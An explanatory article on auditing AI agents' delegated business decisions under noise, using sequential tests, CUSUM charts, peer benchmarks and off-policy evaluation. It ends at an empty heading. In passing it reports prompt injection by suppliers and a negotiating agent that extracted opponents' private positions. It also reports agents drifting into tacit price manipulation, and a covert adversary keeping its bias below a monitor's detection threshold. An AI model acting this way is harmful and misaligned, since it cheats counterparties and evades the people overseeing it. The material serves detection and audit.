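# Judging AI Business Decisions After the Fact When Luck Affects the Results

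## Why one result says little about a decision

Companies have begun to let AI agents choose suppliers, set prices and invest money. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. A delegated decision is a choice that a firm lets an agent make without approving it first. These decisions are hard to judge afterwards because luck strongly affects the results, so a firm can lose money on a sound choice or make money on one distorted by a fault or a fraudster.

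In an invented case, a manufacturer's purchasing agent collects quotes from suppliers A, B and C for a year's supply of machined parts, and signs with B. Twelve months later the contract has cost 6% more than budgeted, and the finance director wants to know whether the agent chose badly.

### The decision and its outcome

The outcome is what happened after the decision, here a cost 6% over budget. Decision quality is how good the choice was given what the agent could have known at the time. Nobody could have known in January that freight rates would jump in June, so the jump has no bearing on the quality of the choice, even though it raised the cost. Good and bad decisions can each be followed by good or bad luck, which gives four combinations.

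| | Contract ends under budget | Contract ends over budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good decision | B had the best quote and delivery record, and freight then got cheaper | B had the best quote and delivery record, and freight rates then jumped for every supplier |
| Bad decision | The agent overlooked a warning that B was near insolvency, and B pulled through | The agent overlooked the same warning, B failed, and the firm paid extra for a replacement |

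The overrun places the case in the right-hand column. Nothing in the figure of 6% identifies the row.

Poker players disparagingly call it "resulting" when someone judges a play by how the hand came out, and reviewers who know the result of a decision tend to do the same. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide for transport officials, adopts the term and the reasoning that the correct play is the one most likely to win, even at 51%, because a player who sticks to it comes out ahead over many hands. That rule works when the stakes on both sides are equal. A buyer also has to weigh the size of each consequence, since a 51% chance of saving a little may not be worth a 49% chance of losing the supplier.

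### How much a 6% overrun can tell

Noise is variation in outcomes caused by things other than the decision, such as changes in freight rates, exchange rates and the price of steel. The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Suppose soundly chosen contracts of this kind come in on budget on average, with a standard deviation of 10% of the budget. If the overruns follow a bell curve, about 27 in every 100 soundly chosen contracts will end at least 6% over budget.

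Suppose next that the finance director suspects the agent has a slight bias that adds 2% to the cost of an average contract. A 6% overrun is about 1.1 times as likely from the biased agent as from a sound one, so it is only weak evidence of bias. A director who put the chance of bias at 10% before the bill arrived should put it at about 11% afterwards.

A bias is easier to detect over more contracts, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The standard error is the standard deviation of an average. For independent results, it equals the standard deviation of one result divided by the square root of the number of results, so over 25 contracts it falls from 10% to 2%. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If the firm's test would wrongly flag a sound agent only 5% of the time, its power to detect a 2% bias is about 7% with one contract and about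 26% with 25. The number of contracts needed rises steeply as the bias gets smaller.

Confounding is a separate problem that a longer record does not fix. It occurs when a third factor affects both the choice and the outcome, creating a misleading correlation between them. For example, B may keep more stock than its rivals, so the agent uses B for urgent orders, which run over budget whoever fills them. B's contracts will then look more expensive than A's even if B is cheaper for any given order. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, found that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, and concluded that adoption helps them grow faster and become more profitable. Simply comparing adopters with other firms could not support that conclusion, because productive firms might well have grown faster without AI pricing.

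The finance director would most like to see the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. If A would have finished 9% over budget, picking B saved the firm money. But A never got the contract, so its final cost is unknown. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016), a teaching note for managers, gives this as one reason not to judge decisions by their results. Another is that results may take a long time to appear. Every method of judging a decision after the fact needs a substitute for the missing figure, whether from similar past cases, a randomly chosen comparison group or a market price.

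### Judging against a stated standard

A firm might try to avoid the problem by checking the agent's choices against an answer key. In machine learning, the entries in such a key are called labels, and each records the supposedly correct answer for one past case. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, considers this approach for an insurer whose system must route each claim to either ordinary handling or specialist review, and finds several weaknesses. The labels may not exist yet, since a claim can take months or years to show how serious it was. Making them may require senior underwriters, doctors or lawyers, which gets expensive if the insurer wants to repeat the test as its systems change. A label may also record only one expert's opinion, or local practice at the time. And if the insurer bases its labels on how claims turned out, luck affects the labels too,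 so a careless decision counts as correct if the claim happened to cause no trouble.

Helzner would keep labels, and he treats a poor score against carefully made ones as important evidence. But he argues that a firm can also check whether the decision-maker combined its information in a way that is consistent with a stated standard of choice. Without knowing how the contract ended, the firm could check whether the purchasing agent would have moved towards C if C had cut its quote, or away from B if the evidence of late deliveries had been stronger.

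His example of such a standard is subjective expected utility. The decision-maker gives each possible consequence of an option a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it matters, then multiplies the two and adds up the products. They then choose the option with the highest total. A firm that cares only about average cost can choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose B quotes £100,000 with a 10% chance of failing, A quotes £103,000 with a 2% chance, and a failure by either would cost a further £60,000. The expected cost is £106,000 for B and £104,200 for A. A is the better choice, although B will finish cheaper at least nine times in ten. Reviewers who looked only at final bills would therefore usually approve if the agent chose B, even though it was the worse decision.

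Consistency is also an incomplete standard. An agent that cared about B's revenue, and chose perfectly in line with that preference, would still be consistent. The standard therefore has to specify the firm's preferences and the probabilities that the evidence supported at the time. Writing these down takes work, and different managers may well disagree about them.

### How a decision goes wrong, and in what pattern

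A decision is corrupted when error, tampering or the agent's own aims make it depart from the firm's interest. These three causes need different remedies, even when they lead to the same invoice.

The most common problem is an honest mistake by the agent, such as reading a quote in euros as if it were in dollars, or relying on a delivery record that belongs to another company with a similar name.

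Interference can come from outside or inside the firm. A supplier might hide text in its quotation that instructs the agent to rank it first (prompt injection). An employee might quietly edit the agent's instructions or its list of approved suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition, led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. One of the high performers, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A firm tricked this way would see a signed contract at a somewhat disappointing price, which is common enough that the price alone wouldn't reveal the trick.

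The agent's own aims are goals or strategies that it acquired in training or in use and that the firm did not choose. A purchasing agent scored on closing deals quickly might come to favour whichever supplier haggles least. Profits can look healthy even when an agent pursues such aims. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a Wharton business school simulation in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, simply by responding to each other's moves. A firm whose agent did this might earn good returns until a regulator intervened.

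Whatever its source, corruption can follow one of three patterns:

- A small bias in every decision, such as 2% on each contract. It moves the average, but by much less than the noise in any single result.
- A bias in a few chosen cases, for instance only in large orders for which B is bidding. An extra 10% on one contract in fifty raises the overall average by 0.2%, so a reviewer has to know which contracts to look at.
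- One large failure, such as committing a year's budget to a supplier on the edge of bankruptcy. Everyone notices the loss. There is only one of it, however, and averaging cannot separate a reckless choice from a reasonable one that met terrible luck.

An outsider who wants to stay hidden has good reason to target only a few chosen cases. Misreading a currency could produce any of the three patterns, depending on how often the error occurs and how large the order is.

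### How far firms delegate such choices in 2026

Most large firms now use agents, but few let them decide much alone. The best figures come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the Bank's survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms completed the full questionnaire and 80% of them had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do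 not let AI decide trades by itself.

Other surveys give very different figures. CIO Dive, a trade news site, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Different definitions of "autonomy" probably explain much of the gap between that 93% and the British survey's 2%. An agent that reorders stock within fixed limits makes delegated decisions in the sense used here, because nobody approves each order, but it would not count as broadly autonomous in the British survey. By that definition, the share of British financial firms that delegate some decisions is well above 2% and could approach half.

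Surveys outside finance also suggest that companies are cautious about letting AI act on its own. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports on 60 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None of the companies fully allowed AI to act autonomously. All the wholesalers and 90% of the retailers limited agents to looking things up, and the 5% of retailers that let agents act at all required human approval. The sample is so small that 5% of retailers may be a single company. For a 2026 study of technology purchasing, the consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement leaders and found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. When asked about organisational barriers, 71% named trust in autonomous decision-making and 48% named the difficulty of auditing decisions.

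A few companies do delegate decisions to AI on a large scale. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators whose terms are binding. Pactum, which sells such negotiators, reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell alone. Firms do not usually disclose whether AI sets their prices, so Adams and colleagues had to infer it from job advertisements. Sledge (2026), in *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing'*, reports a Bank of England survey in which around a third of firms planned to introduce, within a year, pricing tools that respond to demand, up from about a fifth the year before. Those tools include plain algorithms and electronic shelf labels as well as AI. PYMNTS's *Merchants Put AI to Work Without Handing Over the Customer* (2026) found that merchants investing in AI agents for shopping spend the money on building demand and keep control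 of pricing and payments themselves.

Firms also struggle to measure what AI is worth to them. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, most of them still in pilots, and that 55% had difficulty measuring the value of their AI, rising to 76% among large institutions. Those answers concern AI deployments as a whole, which at least produce many results, while a single supplier contract produces only one.

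### Procurement, pricing and investment

The three kinds of decision differ in how many of each there are, how soon the results arrive, and whether a market provides a benchmark.

Procurement is usually the hardest to judge. A firm may sign only a few large contracts a year, and the final cost of each can take months or years to emerge. BCG found that gains inside the purchasing department, such as speed, tend to appear before better terms from suppliers. Custom-made parts also have no public price for comparison. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeated Pactum's claim that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and saved 3% on average. Two thousand results are plenty to reduce the effect of luck, but the size of the saving still depends on what price one assumes a human buyer would have got.

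Pricing produces far more decisions. Bank Underground's *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (2026) explains that algorithms lower the cost of changing a price. A shop that once revised its prices each season can therefore do it daily and see the effect on sales within hours, and it can often see its rivals' prices too. But it cannot see how much it would have sold at another price that same afternoon. A discount today may also only bring forward next week's sales, so counting the results overstates how much independent evidence the shop has.

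Investment decisions have the best benchmark, a market index. If a fund falls 6% in a month when the index falls 7%, comparing the two removes much of the luck. Prices are available every day, but a long-term investment may need years to prove right or wrong. Holdings also tend to rise and fall together, so two hundred stocks in one industry can behave more like a handful of separate bets than like two hundred.

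## How many results it takes to detect a small bias

The number of results a firm needs depends on the size of the bias, d, and the standard deviation of the outcomes, s. Suppose the manufacturer's agent also makes routine purchases of about £10,000 each. The firm knows what a sound buyer would pay on average, and the prices of individual purchases vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20%. The finance director suspects that the agent overpays by 2%.

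### The basic calculation

The firm averages n results and compares the average with the benchmark. If the results are independent, the standard error of the average is s/√n. A common test raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below the benchmark, which happens to a sound agent 5% of the time.

The firm also wants 80% power. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so the agent's true average has to sit 0.84 standard errors beyond the alarm line. The bias must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d = 2.80 × s/√n and solving for n gives:

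n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² = 7.84 × (s/d)²

If the bias is 2% and the noise is 20%, s/d is 10 and n is 784, which takes three years to reach at five purchases a week. A test for overpayment alone, like the one used for the power figures for 25 contracts above, would need about 618 purchases.

This assumes the firm knows the benchmark exactly. If it compares the agent's purchases with a human buyer's instead, luck affects both averages and the variance of the difference doubles. Each group then needs 1,568 purchases, or 3,136 in all.

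By the same formula, a small bias in investment decisions takes much longer to detect. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the yearly gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's. If an agent loses 1% a year against the benchmark and the tracking error is 5%, s/d is 5 and the firm needs 196 years of returns. Using monthly returns doesn't shorten the wait. The average loss per month is a twelfth of 1%, but the monthly noise is smaller only by a factor of the square root of twelve, so the firm needs 2,352 months, which is again 196 years.

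### Why a smaller bias can cost more

Halving the bias halves the loss on each purchase but quadruples the number of purchases before the firm is likely to notice. The total loss by then doubles, because it equals n × d, or 7.84 × s²/d.

| Bias | Purchases needed | Total overpaid by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 196 | £78,400 |
| 2% | 784 | £156,800 |
| 1% | 3,136 | £313,600 |
| 0.5% | 12,544 | £627,200 |

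The firm has to keep buying long enough to reach these totals. Over a fixed period, such as a year with 260 purchases, a 1% bias costs half as much as a 2% bias, and the firm will probably detect neither. The table matters most for an agent that makes thousands of purchases a year, or for one model that many departments use.

Noise's contribution to the total loss is proportional to s², so halving s cuts that contribution by three quarters. A firm usually has more control over how it measures outcomes than over the size of a bias it has not yet found.

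### Checking after every purchase

The firm doesn't need to wait for all 784 purchases if the evidence is already clear after 300. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the firm can update after each result. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is from a biased agent than from a sound one. With 20% noise, a purchase 6% over the benchmark has a ratio of about 1.025, and one exactly on the benchmark has a ratio slightly below 1. The firm multiplies the ratios as the results come in. It declares the agent biased if the product reaches an upper limit, clears the agent if the product reaches a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next purchase.

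The limits depend on the error rates the firm will accept. For 80% power and a 2.5% chance of wrongly accusing a sound agent of overpaying, the same chance as in the upper half of the two-sided test, the limits are 0.80/0.025 = 32 and 0.20/0.975, or about 0.2. Formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) then give an average of about 491 purchases if the agent has the 2% bias and 292 if it is sound. The fixed test takes 784 in either case, though a single run of the sequential test can take longer than that.

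Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that the SPRT needs the fewest results on average of all tests with the same error rates. The proof requires independent results from an unchanging distribution, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*. When the two error rates are equal, Doerks and colleagues put the reduction from a fixed sample size between 36% and 75%, and at a typical 5% error rate it is 51%. Both the fixed and the sequential sample sizes scale with (s/d)², so halving the bias still quadruples the number of results needed and doubles the total loss.

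The SPRT needs far fewer results when outcomes are less noisy. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to pass-or-fail tests of AI agents. Suppose the test checks whether an agent's pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. By the paper's formula, it takes about 37 runs on average if the rate hasn't changed and 43 if it has dropped. Large effects are also easier to detect. Wikipedia's *Sequential probability ratio test* cites work by Spiegelhalter and colleagues showing that the test could have helped identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered patients, well before he was exposed.

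### Noticing when a sound agent goes wrong

The SPRT is suited to an agent that has been biased since its first purchase. If an agent works well for two years and becomes biased only when someone edits its instructions, the SPRT would still count its earlier good record in its favour. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this problem. After each purchase, the firm takes the excess over the benchmark, subtracts half the bias it is looking for, and adds the result to a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero, the firm resets it to zero, so past savings cannot hide later overpayment. A total above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

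A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), gives a formula by David Siegmund that links the two. If the firm accepts one false alarm per 10,000 purchases on average, the threshold in the example is about £78,000 and the chart takes about 605 purchases to detect a new 2% bias. With one false alarm per 1,000 purchases, the delay is about 243 purchases, and with one per 100,000 it is about 1,046. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds around 400 purchases to the delay, which may be worthwhile if every alarm means suspending the agent.

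The delay depends on how much evidence each result carries. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible average delay is the natural logarithm of the average number of observations between false alarms, divided by the average evidence per observation, where evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The paper estimates that when a language model begins to make things up, each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, enough to detect the change within a token or two. A purchase with a bias d of 2% and noise s of 20% supplies d²/(2s²) = 0.005 units, 1/700 as much. For the purchasing chart, the rule gives 1,842 purchases, about three times Siegmund's figure, because one false alarm per 10,000 purchases isn't rare enough for the rule to be accurate when each purchase carries so little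 evidence.

CUSUM also changes how the total loss depends on the size of the bias. If the firm retunes the chart to a 1% bias and keeps the same spacing between false alarms, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 1,480 purchases. The total overpayment rises from about £121,000 to £148,000. It doesn't double because the delay gets closer to the ordinary wait for a false alarm as the bias shrinks, which is a weakness of the chart.

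*Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers* (Philips, Yashchin and Stein, 2003) shows that CUSUM can detect in 40 months that a fund manager is only matching the benchmark. The paper notes a common claim that it takes 40 years to tell whether a portfolio beats its benchmark. Part of the gain in speed comes from the same trade-off of accepting more false alarms. For a good manager whose average annual lead over the benchmark is half the annual tracking error, Siegmund's formula implies that a chart that takes 40 months to detect the loss of this lead will also raise a false alarm about once every 82 months. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, as the paper proposes, but an alarm would be a poor basis for dismissal.

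CUSUM is slow to react to one enormous loss because it works best at adding up small ones. Bourazas recommends running it beside a simpler chart that checks each result separately and raises an alarm at three standard deviations. For the purchasing agent, the second chart would immediately flag a purchase 60% over the benchmark.

### Using other information to remove luck

So far the firm has looked only at the price it paid, but it often knows more, such as what other buyers paid that week or how far freight rates rose. Economists studied which of these facts deserve weight when they asked how an employer should pay an agent whose effort it cannot see. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved that an extra signal can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome carries. Economists now call this the informativeness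 principle. In symbols, a signal y adds nothing to an outcome x when the joint probability of x and y, given the action a, factors into g(x, y) × h(x, a), because the distribution of y given x then doesn't depend on a.

In his example, a firm pays a repairman according to how long a machine keeps running, but the machine may also stop because of a component he does not service. If the firm can find out which component failed, it should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control, because the cause of the breakdown helps the firm interpret the running time.

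The same rule excludes some facts. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a householder who can take precautions against a burglary but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. The burglary is therefore evidence about the precautions, but the size of the loss adds none. Similarly, a supplier's collapse may be evidence that a purchasing agent checked the supplier carelessly, but the cost of the emergency replacement mostly reflects how busy other suppliers were that month. A reviewer who judges the agent more harshly because the replacement was expensive is responding to luck.

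The theorem is about pay for people who dislike risk, and software needs no pay. But the best contract in Holmström's model depends on the same likelihood ratio as the SPRT, so the statistical part of the principle also applies to AI agents. The principle does not rank signals by value, and Holmström notes that it assumes the signal costs nothing to collect. He adds that a firm can save money by gathering the extra information only after a bad outcome. This works for a worker who knows the rule and wants to avoid a penalty, but it works less well for finding corrupted decisions, because the firm would never examine those that happened to turn out well.

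Comparison with peers is the most useful application. The firm can subtract the best-fitting multiple of a benchmark from each result. The benchmark should be affected by the same luck, as the average price other buyers paid for similar goods would be. If the correlation between the benchmark and the noise is r, the remaining variance is s² × (1 − r²). At r = 0.9 that is 19% of the original, so the required number of purchases falls from 784 to about 149, and the CUSUM delay falls from about 605 to 175. With a weaker benchmark, at r = 0.5, the firm still needs 588 purchases.

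Companies do not always make this adjustment for people. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, they often leave chief executives' bonuses unadjusted for industry performance, so oil executives can gain when oil prices rise. Investors do use the adjustment, and Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version of the Philips, Yashchin and Stein method that adds comparison with a peer group.

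A peer comparison can also subtract part of the bias the firm is trying to detect if the other buyers use agents built on the same model, since those agents may share its flaws. If the peers overpay by 1% and the firm's agent overpays by 2%, the number of purchases needed to detect the bias more than triples. Holmström warns that fully filtering oil prices out of oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's job includes deciding when to buy steel, comparing its price with that week's steel price would remove the effect of bad timing. The firm would do better to use the average price over the whole period in which the agent could have bought.

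### Why most alarms can be false

Even a test that performs as designed can produce mostly false alarms when corruption is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and 1 in 100 is corrupted. A test with 80% power flags 80 of the 100 corrupted agents. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 uncorrupted ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct.

Raising the test's power hardly increases the share of alarms that are right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) does the same calculation for software that detects AI-written essays. Even when the software catches 95% of the real cases, only about 16% of its alarms are right. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that this rate limits the performance of systems that look for hackers on a network. If the purchasing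 test had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 62% of its alarms would be right, but it would need about 1,331 purchases per agent instead of 784.

A less demanding option is to retest only the agents that the first test flagged, using new purchases. About 72% of the agents that fail both tests would be corrupted. But only 64% of corrupted agents would fail both, and the second test takes another three years at five purchases a week. Checking other evidence, such as the agents' logs and instructions, would be quicker.

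Detectors that directly read an agent's actions face the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that ranked a random attack above a random non-attack 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the detector was set to catch 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. A firm whose agent often handles odd but legitimate orders should therefore expect more false alarms than a supplier's test results suggest.

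Published tests can hide this by including too many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of flags were correct, but 144 of its 165 test runs had failed. It also notes that no real deployment fails that often and that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

The 14% figure assumes that 1 agent in 100 is corrupted, and few firms have a good basis for that number. If the true share were 1 in 10, 64% of the same test's alarms would be correct. Whatever the share, an alarm multiplies the odds of corruption by 16 (80% divided by 5%), so a firm can report that multiplier and let readers apply it to their own starting estimates.

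### Where the formulas fail

The sample sizes above apply to bell-shaped noise. Real costs often have heavier tails, so a few extreme results contribute much of the total. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations make an average as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. The answer is 120 for a symmetric distribution with heavy tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and 543 for a lopsided one with extremes on one side only (a Pareto distribution with exponent three). Purchasing costs may well resemble the lopsided case, because a supplier's failure can double a bill but nothing comparable can make it negative. A firm can reduce the problem by analysing rare disasters separately, though it then has very few of them to learn from.

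Correlation between results makes a small bias even harder to detect. If every pair of purchases has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because the same exchange rate affects them all, the standard error never falls below s × √0.01, or 2%, however many purchases the firm makes. The power to detect a 2% bias then stays below about 17%. Peer comparison helps because it removes the luck that the purchases and the benchmark share.

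Dependence between results also makes false alarms more frequent in sequential tests. Bourazas describes a CUSUM chart designed to give one false alarm per 200 observations. When each result has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the chart gives one every 38 observations. The usual remedy is to model the dependence and monitor what the model cannot predict. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed charts that control false alarms without assuming independent results, but these still need a correct description of normal behaviour. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested such detectors on records from real forecasting systems and got an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold it tried. It recommends reporting how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data. A firm could measure this by running its chart over a period when it trusts the agent.

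A firm that needs three years of purchases to detect a bias will probably change the model behind its agent several times in that period, and results from the old model are little evidence about the new one. Reference data also goes out of date. *Structural Baselines* reports that after an agent's settings were changed, its detector became less accurate when it kept comparing the agent with its old successful runs. Collecting new reference runs restored the accuracy.

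The formulas also assume that the bias is the same in every purchase. If the agent overpays by 10% only when B is bidding, which happens in one purchase in fifty, detecting the bias in the overall average would take 78,400 purchases. A reviewer who knew to look only at B's bids would need about 32 of them, or about 1,600 purchases in all. A reviewer who tests each supplier separately has to allow for the extra false alarms from running so many tests. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor has little or no power to detect a change when the quantity it tracks is poorly matched to that change, and proposes letting the monitor learn from past data which changes to look for.

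The delays above assume that the agent does not adjust its bias to evade the test. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an adversary who knows how many false alarms the monitor allows can keep its effect so small that detection takes about as long as a false alarm would. If the agent may be such an adversary, a chart that has raised no alarm is weak evidence that the agent is unbiased.

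## Estimating from past records what other decisions would have earned

A firm can use a benchmark price to tell that its purchasing agent overpays, but not which other choices would have been cheaper, and many goods have no benchmark. The firm can sometimes use its own records to estimate what other choices would have cost. A policy is the rule, possibly partly random, that a decider uses to turn information into a choice. Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would have done. If an agent usually bought from supplier A and occasionally from B, the purchases from B give some idea of what buying from B every time would have cost.

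This method estimates how a rule would have performed overall, so it can't settle a dispute about one contract. It may show that always choosing B would have saved 4% over the year, but not what B would have charged for a particular order in March.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 purchases with a budget of 100 each. For each purchase, it randomly picks option A with probability 0.9 or option B with probability 0.1. These probabilities are called propensities. A's purchases cost 104 on average and B's cost 100, both with a standard deviation of 20. The firm doesn't know these averages and wants to estimate the average cost per purchase under "always B", which is 100.

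### Predicting costs with a model

The firm can fit a statistical model that predicts the cost of a purchase from the supplier and the circumstances, such as the size of the order. It then predicts what each of the 1,000 purchases would have cost from B, and averages the predictions. If q(x, a) is the predicted cost of option a in circumstances x, and π(x) is the new policy's choice, the estimate is:

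(1/n) × Σ q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) calls this the direct method. It is unbiased only if the model's errors average to zero over the choices the new policy would make. A model fitted to 900 purchases from A and 100 from B may describe A well and B badly. If the model has the wrong form, more records won't correct it.

### Weighting by propensity

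Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of costs. The firm takes the purchases where the agent happened to choose what the new policy would have chosen. It multiplies each cost by a weight w, which is 1 divided by the propensity of that choice, and gives every other purchase a weight of zero. The estimate is:

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ × costᵢ

Each purchase from B has one chance in ten of entering the sum and counts ten times when it does. These two factors cancel, so the estimate is unbiased. The argument requires that the propensities are correct and that the old policy gave some chance to every option the new one might pick, a condition called overlap.

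Weighting can also remove the confounding caused by giving B the urgent orders, if the log records which orders were urgent. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 orders are urgent. Urgent orders cost 120 with B and 124 with A, and the rest cost 98 with B and 102 with A. The agent gives B half of the urgent orders but only 5% of the others. B's average purchase then costs about 109.6 and A's about 103.2, so B looks more expensive even though it is 4 cheaper on both kinds of order. Weighting B's urgent orders by 2 and its ordinary ones by 20 gives an estimate of 100.2 for "always B", which is correct.

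The weakness of plain weighting is its high variance. In the original example, its standard error is about 9.7 because the estimate depends on how many purchases B happened to get. If B happens to get 110 purchases instead of 100, the estimate rises to about 110 even though B's prices are the same.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) develops the method for search advertising and addresses a related problem, which is that a few records with huge weights can dominate the sum. The researchers drop records whose weight exceeds a limit and separately calculate how much the dropped records could change the answer. This gives one interval for ordinary sampling error and another for the dropped records. If the first is wide, the firm needs more records of the same kind. If the second is wide, the old policy rarely led to the decisions the new one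 would make, and the firm should change how it collects data.

### Self-normalised weighting

A simple change removes most of the variance in the example. The firm divides by the sum of the weights and not by the number of purchases:

Σ wᵢ × costᵢ / Σ wᵢ

When the propensity is the same for every order, this is the average cost of the roughly 100 purchases from B, and its standard error is 20/√100 = 2. In general, the estimate is slightly biased in small samples because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. This bias disappears as records accumulate, if there is overlap. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that the method relies on the weights averaging 1. Without full overlap they average less, and the estimate stays biased however many records there are. A search for the best-scoring policy could then favour one that makes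 decisions the records don't cover, because dividing by a smaller average weight inflates its score.

### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction for each purchase, then uses the weighted records to correct it:

(1/n) × Σ [ q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ × (costᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. Let Δ be the model's error, p the true propensity, p̂ the recorded one, and δ = 1 − p/p̂. Dudík and colleagues showed that the size of the bias is the average of Δ for the direct method, the average of δ times the true cost for plain weighting, and the average of Δ × δ for the doubly robust estimator.

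Suppose the log records B's propensity as 0.12 when it was really 0.10, so δ is one sixth, and the model predicts a cost of 98 when the true cost is 100. Plain weighting gives 83.3 on average, the direct method gives 98 and the doubly robust estimator gives about 99.7. In self-normalised weighting, this error cancels because it affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally, but it would not cancel if it differed between urgent and ordinary orders.

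A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights multiply only the model's prediction errors. The table gives the standard error of each estimate of "always B".

| Estimator | B chosen 10% of the time | B chosen 2% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weighting | 9.7 | 22.6 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Doubly robust, with a model that explains half the variance | 1.5 | 3.2 |

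Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets in which they knew the correct answer for every case. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case and repeated the exercise 500 times. The direct method was badly biased because its simple model fitted poorly. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the lower variance. However, no method is best in every situation. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) points out that accuracy varies greatly with the policy, the number of options and the noise, and that one can rarely tell from the logs alone which estimator is closest to the truth. A firm would do well to calculate several estimates and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

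Even a standard error of 2 is too large to reliably detect the difference of 4 between suppliers that the firm is looking for. With self-normalised weighting, the standard error of that difference is about 2.1, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it about 47% of the time. At a propensity of 0.02, the test would detect it 14% of the time.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends calculating the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², and rejecting an estimate if it is below 1% of the number of records. In the example, the effective sample size is about 100 out of 1,000, or about 20 at the lower propensity, so both estimates pass. The rule screens out very unreliable estimates, but one that passes can still miss a 4% saving most of the time.

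### Finding an AI agent's propensities

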